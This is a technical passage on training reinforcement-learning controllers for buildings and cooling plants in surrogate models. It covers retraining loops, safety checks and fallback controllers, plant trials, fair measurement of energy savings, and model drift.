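A physics-based simulator can respond to any action, including those missing from the records. It has its own errors, but a policy that never trained in it cannot have learned to exploit them.

Cespedes Cubides, Laursen and Jradi (2026), in *Accelerating Optimal Building Control Through Reinforcement Learning with Surrogate Building Models*, trained a policy in a surrogate model and tested it in BOPTEST's detailed simulation of a five-zone office. The surrogate combined simplified heat-flow equations with parameters fitted to data from that simulation. Some of its predictions were poor, with a typical error in fan power of about 75% of the average, but it ran 300,000 training steps in 1.13 hours, compared with 12.6 hours for BOPTEST. In two winter scenarios in BOPTEST, the unchanged policy used over 24% less energy than the standard controller.

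After another 100,000 training steps in BOPTEST itself, the saving rose from 24% to nearly 29%. The 24% is the better guide to what a surrogate-trained policy can achieve, because the 29% comes from the simulation in which the policy had just trained. In a real building, 100,000 steps of 15 minutes would take almost three years. The final policy also ventilated less, so carbon dioxide often reached 1,000 to 1,100 parts per million, whereas the standard controller kept it below 800.

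### A heating season in a simulated office

Coraci and colleagues simulated a whole project, from the first records to repeated retraining. An EnergyPlus model of a 9,300 m² office in Turin, with radiators and a 470 kW gas boiler, represented the real building. They never trained the policy in EnergyPlus, and they ran each day of the heating season only once, as in a real building.

The first records came from November, when a rule-based controller set the heating system's water temperature between 40 and 70 °C depending on the weather. An LSTM learned to predict the indoor temperature 15 minutes ahead from the previous 12 hours of temperatures, sunshine, heating power and time. The policy chose the heating power directly, so it could exploit errors in the predicted temperature but not in predicted energy use. The policy had to keep the office between 20 and 22 °C from 7:00 to 19:00, Monday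 to Saturday.

Each policy then ran in EnergyPlus for about two weeks, unless it failed one of two safety checks:

- **Comfort, every day.** The sum of all temperature deviations outside the comfort band had to stay below the rule-based controller's daily average, with a separate limit for Mondays.
- **Energy, every week.** Consumption could be at most 5% above an estimate of what the rule-based controller would have used.

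After a failure, the rule-based controller took over for the rest of the two weeks. Coraci and colleagues then added the new data to the records and retrained both the LSTM and the policy.

The first three policies failed the comfort check after one, three and one days. The fourth started on 16 January, after 76 days of data, and from then until 31 March every policy met the safety requirements. In that period, temperature violations totalled 34.8 °C, over 80% less than the 200.0 °C the rule-based controller would have had in the same weather. Energy use was almost the same, at 286 MWh instead of 288 MWh.

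#### Predicted and actual performance

The table compares the LSTM's predictions for the first four policies with the results of their trials in EnergyPlus. The predicted saving is relative to the energy the office actually used over the same dates, almost always under the rule-based controller.

| Records up to | Predicted energy saving | Predicted violations (°C per day) | Violations in the trial (°C per day) | Length of trial (days) |
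|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November | 39% | 0.08 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 15 December | 40% | 0.05 | 12.5 | 3 |
| 31 December | 25% | 0.30 | 14.2 | 1 |
| 15 January | 14% | 0.71 | 0.73 | 16 |

An engineer who trusted the LSTM would have chosen the second policy, which had the highest predicted saving and the fewest predicted violations. On Monday 18 December, that policy left the office outside the comfort band for the whole working day, by about 0.75 °C on average. The fourth policy had the worst predicted results, but its predicted violations were close to the actual ones. It was also predicted to save energy, but in its 16-day trial it used 4% more than the rule-based controller would have. This may be partly because EnergyPlus received a water temperature calculated from the chosen heating power, a conversion that the LSTM did not simulate.

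The comparison is rough because the trials had different weather from the records and the first three were very short. But nobody could have predicted the first policy's failure from the LSTM's accuracy either. The first LSTM had the lowest error in rollouts on its own training records, 0.22 °C, yet the policy trained in it failed on its first day. The LSTM used to train the first successful policy had an error of 0.31 °C.

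#### What the 80% leaves out

The reduction of more than 80% excludes the five days of failed trials, which had 54.3 °C of violations, more than the two and a half months that followed. Over the whole season, including the months of data collection, the reduction was roughly a fifth.

The daily limit also became looser as the rule-based controller performed worse in colder weather. For Tuesdays to Saturdays, it rose from 1.41 to 4.27 °C. The looser limit doesn't explain the fourth policy's success, since the policy's average of 0.73 °C was below even the original limit. However, the policy used 8% more energy than estimated from 1 to 14 February, which is hard to reconcile with passing a weekly limit of 5%.

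It is also unclear how much the policies' mistakes helped to correct the LSTM. The policies had controlled the office on only five of the first 76 days, so most of the new data came from rule-based operation in colder weather. Coraci and colleagues suggest that the early policies failed because they had not trained on such weather. Retraining on more data worked, but the study does not show that it worked by removing errors the policies had exploited.

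### The retraining loop

A project can organise retraining as follows:

1. Run the policy on the plant for one or two weeks with a fallback controller ready, and log every reading, action and takeover.
2. Start the surrogate from measured states during that period, replay the policy's actions and the actual weather, and record the errors with their signs.
3. Add the new data to the records and refit the surrogate.
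4. Repeat the tests of how the surrogate responds to changed actions, and the check of its stated uncertainty.
5. Retrain the policy in the refitted surrogate.
6. Test the new policy in a different model before it returns to the plant.

New data can correct an exploited error because running the policy repeatedly creates the conditions in which the error occurs. Suppose the surrogate predicts that an office stays at 25.0 °C if the cooling is off from 16:00 to 17:00, but the office actually reaches 26.2 °C. Because of this prediction, the policy switches the cooling off every afternoon, so one working week adds 20 records of the actual temperature. The refitted surrogate predicts a higher temperature, the reward then includes the discomfort, and the retrained policy leaves the cooling on. The retrained policy may exploit another error, so one round is seldom enough.

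Twenty records among 35,000 have little effect on the average loss. The engineer may have to give them more weight, but too much weight can make the network worse at predicting how the building behaves in other seasons.

The loop corrects underestimates of energy use more readily than overestimates, because a policy avoids actions predicted to use a lot of energy and so never collects data about them. Occasional exploration can supply that data. BCOOLER, the controller that Luo and colleagues tested in two commercial cooling plants, scored up to 100,000 candidate actions every five minutes. It usually chose the action with the lowest predicted energy use after adding a margin based on how much its networks' predictions differed. Occasionally it subtracted the margin instead, which favoured actions with uncertain results. The team retrained the networks every day.

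Strict safety checks slow the correction because they end a trial just when the surrogate's error becomes visible. As a result, Coraci and colleagues' first three policies produced only five days of data in more than six weeks.

### Trials on the plant

A trial on the plant is the only direct test of a saving. In the trial, the policy can at first only recommend actions, then control part of the equipment, and finally control all of it.

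The data-centre trial by Zhan and colleagues ran in stages during 2024. The operator first let the policy control four of the 10 or 11 air-cooling units in each of two server rooms, then six, then all of them. The remaining units kept their usual feedback controllers. The policy never broke a safety or operating limit, including the 25 °C limit for the air entering the servers.

The reward did not use a learned or metered energy value. Zhan and colleagues calculated its energy term from the controls, as a weighted sum of the cubed fan speeds and the valve openings:

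energy term = −β₁ Σ f³ − β₃ Σ o

No network error can distort this term, but the weights β₁ and β₃ are not measured costs. They only bring the parts of the reward to a similar scale, so the policy might trade fan power for chilled water at the wrong rate. This can't inflate the reported savings, which come from the cooling units' electricity use divided by that of the servers:

| Units under the policy | Reduction in room A | Reduction in room B |
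|---|---|---|
| Four | 15 to 18% | 14% |
| Six | 16% | 16% |
| All | 21% | 20% |

These comparisons use much less data than the trial's total of more than 2,000 hours. The baseline is 14 hours of conventional control in each room, on 5 and 6 May. The result for all units comes from 24 hours in November for room A and about 55 hours for room B. Zhan and colleagues selected periods with similar server loads, which is reasonable, but selecting periods after seeing the results can bias a comparison. Their later comparison of two 14-day periods is stronger, although the policy controlled only four units.

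The savings are also small compared with the site's total consumption. In room B, the cooling units' electricity fell from 6.0 to 4.9% of the servers', a saving of about 1.2% of server electricity. Zhan and colleagues also checked whether the policy had merely moved consumption to the chilled-water system. The speed of the water pumps and the temperature of the incoming water stayed stable after the policy took over. The servers produce the same heat either way, so the chillers' load should hardly change, but only a meter on the chillers could confirm this.

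#### The 22-server testbed

Zhan and colleagues built a testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit, because some of the methods they wanted to try might overheat the servers in a working data centre. They lowered the air temperature limit to 22 °C to make the task harder, then compared their policy with conventional feedback control, model predictive control and four other reinforcement-learning methods. Each method ran for six hours at low, medium and high server load.

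Two of the other learning methods saved energy but let the air get too warm. Zhan and colleagues report that their policy had no violations and the best efficiency at every load. The tests were short, at six hours per setting, but the testbed's cooling unit contained its own compressor. Unlike the data-centre figures, the comparison therefore includes the electricity used to produce cold as well as to move air.

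### Measuring savings fairly

Suppose a plant under its old controller uses 200 kWh per hour in hot weather and 100 in cool weather, and a new policy saves exactly 10% in both. If 60% of the old controller's hours were hot but only 40% of the policy's were, average hourly use is 160 kWh under the old controller and 126 kWh under the policy. The policy then appears to save 21% instead of 10%.

The trials by Luo and colleagues show how to avoid this. BCOOLER and the existing rule-based controller took turns every day for three months, so both met similar weather and the same days of the week. The team discarded the first two hours after each change of controller, because the plant was still affected by the previous one. They sorted the remaining hours into groups by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the controllers only within each group:

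saving = Σ_g w_g · (B_g − P_g) / B_g

B_g and P_g are the average hourly consumption in group g under the baseline and the policy, and w_g is the share of time spent in that group. This calculation gave the savings mentioned earlier of 9% at a university campus and 13% at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

The baseline was also fair, because engineers had tuned the rule-based controller before the trials. However, BCOOLER saved less in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment ran near its limits. The trials also took place between the hot and cold seasons, so the savings over a whole year might be different. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the work as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but describes it as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout.

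#### Adapting the method to other buildings

Two hours may be enough for a chiller plant but not for a heavy building. If the building's time constant is 20 hours, 90% of an initial temperature difference remains after two hours. If the policy cools the walls on Tuesday, the building needs less cooling under the old controller on Wednesday, so the measured saving is too small. Alternating by the week and discarding the first day or two reduces this effect.

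The adjustment should use only quantities that the policy can't influence, such as outdoor temperature. Cooling load is less suitable, because a policy can lower it by not cooling empty rooms. Comparing only hours with equal loads would then hide part of the saving.

The trial must also be long enough to distinguish a saving from daily variation in consumption. If daily consumption still varies by 10% after the adjustment, and each controller runs for n independent days, the standard error of the saving is about 10% × √(2/n). With 45 days each, the 95% margin is about ±4 percentage points. With 14 days each, it is about ±7, so the trial could not reliably distinguish a saving of 5% from none.

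#### Fixing the baseline in advance

If alternating isn't possible, the engineer can estimate what the old controller would have used. Coraci and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the days under the rule-based controller:

daily energy = c₀ + c₁ · outdoor temperature + c₂ · sunshine

Because their building was simulated, they could also run the rule-based controller through the same weather and check the formula. The formula's total for 16 January to 31 March was less than 1% too high, but its errors had partly cancelled. For the second half of March, it overestimated the baseline by 11%, probably because most of its data came from colder months. The policy's savings in those two weeks were 21% when measured against the formula, but 12% against the true baseline.

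Someone who chose the dates afterwards could therefore report a much larger saving. Before the trial starts, the parties should agree on its dates, the baseline and its settings, the meters, the adjustment and the reasons for excluding data. Hours under the fallback controller should count towards the policy's result, since they are part of what the owner gets. The agreement should also cover comfort and air quality, so that a colder or stuffier building doesn't pass as an efficient one.

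### Drift and fallback controllers

A policy that passed its trial can perform worse later because the plant has changed. Luo and colleagues describe how dirt and mineral deposits gradually reduce a chiller's efficiency over months or years, and how cleaning then quickly restores it. Temperature sensors also drift, and recalibrating them makes their readings jump.

Naug and colleagues compared a fixed policy with one they retrained every week. Each week they moved a three-month window of training data forward by seven days and updated both the LSTM energy models and the policy. To save time, they retrained only the LSTM layers and left the earlier layers unchanged. Those earlier layers turn the readings into features. The large overlap between successive windows helped the models retain what they had learned.

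In mid-October, colder weather made the ventilation unit switch to another heating coil. The fixed model kept predicting the old pattern, while the retrained one adapted within about a week. Over 31 weeks, the retrained policy reduced heating energy by 7% on average, while the fixed policy increased it by 55%. Both policies reduced cooling energy by about 13%.

These savings are weak evidence because they are predictions from the learned models, not meter readings. The fixed policy was also last trained in warm weather, so much of the difference comes from a season missing from its training rather than from equipment wear. An initial dataset covering a whole year would probably have helped as much as several weeks of retraining.

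An engineer can detect drift by tracking the surrogate's error on new measurements, and retrain when the error exceeds the range seen in earlier tests. Returning to the old controller for one day every two weeks also gives a running estimate of the policy's savings. This estimate reveals a decline that the surrogate's error might not show, for example if the surrogate is still accurate but the policy no longer suits the building.

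#### When to take control away

A fallback controller limits the damage before anyone knows that something has changed. It should not depend on the surrogate, or the same error could mislead both controllers. Coraci and colleagues checked comfort once a day, so the bad Monday in December was over before the rules took control. CLUE's fallback checks the surrogate's uncertainty before every action, but it can miss errors where the estimated uncertainty is low. A project can combine this check with an hourly limit on measured temperatures.

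In Luo and colleagues' trials, the building management system checked each of BCOOLER's actions for safety and could change it before it reached the equipment. The team discovered some faulty sensor data only after noticing that BCOOLER had lost control of the plant, so recording when this happens also helps find faults.

Zhan and colleagues filtered out faulty readings and averaged each action with the previous four. With five-minute steps, averaging prevents sudden jumps but delays the response by about ten minutes. That delay is acceptable for slow temperature changes but might not be for a sudden rise in server load.

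### Repairing a surrogate with human judgements

Collecting new data can be expensive or risky. In July 2026, Bhamidipaty and colleagues proposed instead correcting a surrogate by asking people which of two simulated transitions is more realistic. The question must be about realism rather than success, because someone asked for the better route through a maze might choose a shortcut through a wall.

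If the surrogate gives the two transitions the probabilities p_A and p_B, training treats the chance that the person picks A as

P(A preferred to B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

Suppose the surrogate gives a probability of 0.2 to a realistic move and 0.6 to a move through a wall. The formula gives only a 25% chance that the person picks the realistic move. When the person picks it, training adjusts the surrogate's weights to raise that 25%, which makes the move through the wall less likely in later rollouts.

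Random questions waste most of the effort on moves the surrogate already predicts correctly. The proposed method, RENEW, starts more of its questions from states where an ensemble's predictions disagree. With 1,600 answers, it raised the share of correctly predicted moves in a 10 × 10 maze from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% for random questions. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, RENEW made the surrogate more accurate, while random questions made it less accurate.

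So far this has been demonstrated only in small games and simple control tasks. The answers came from a program that knew the true dynamics, whereas people would make mistakes. The experiments measured prediction error and uncertainty but did not test whether policies trained in the repaired surrogates did better. Judgements also carry little information. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained surrogates from scratch with random questions, they needed about a million answers to match 1,000 recorded transitions.

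The method is limited in energy systems because Bhamidipaty and colleagues target only coarse errors and do not aim to train a surrogate to model thermodynamics. An operator could reject a simulated room that cools by 3 °C in 15 minutes with the cooling off, but no one can tell by inspection whether a chiller should use 2.0 or 1.7 kWh, or notice a drift of 0.02 °C per step. Errors of that size are enough to mislead a policy, and correcting them requires measurements from the plant, preferably under planned excitation.
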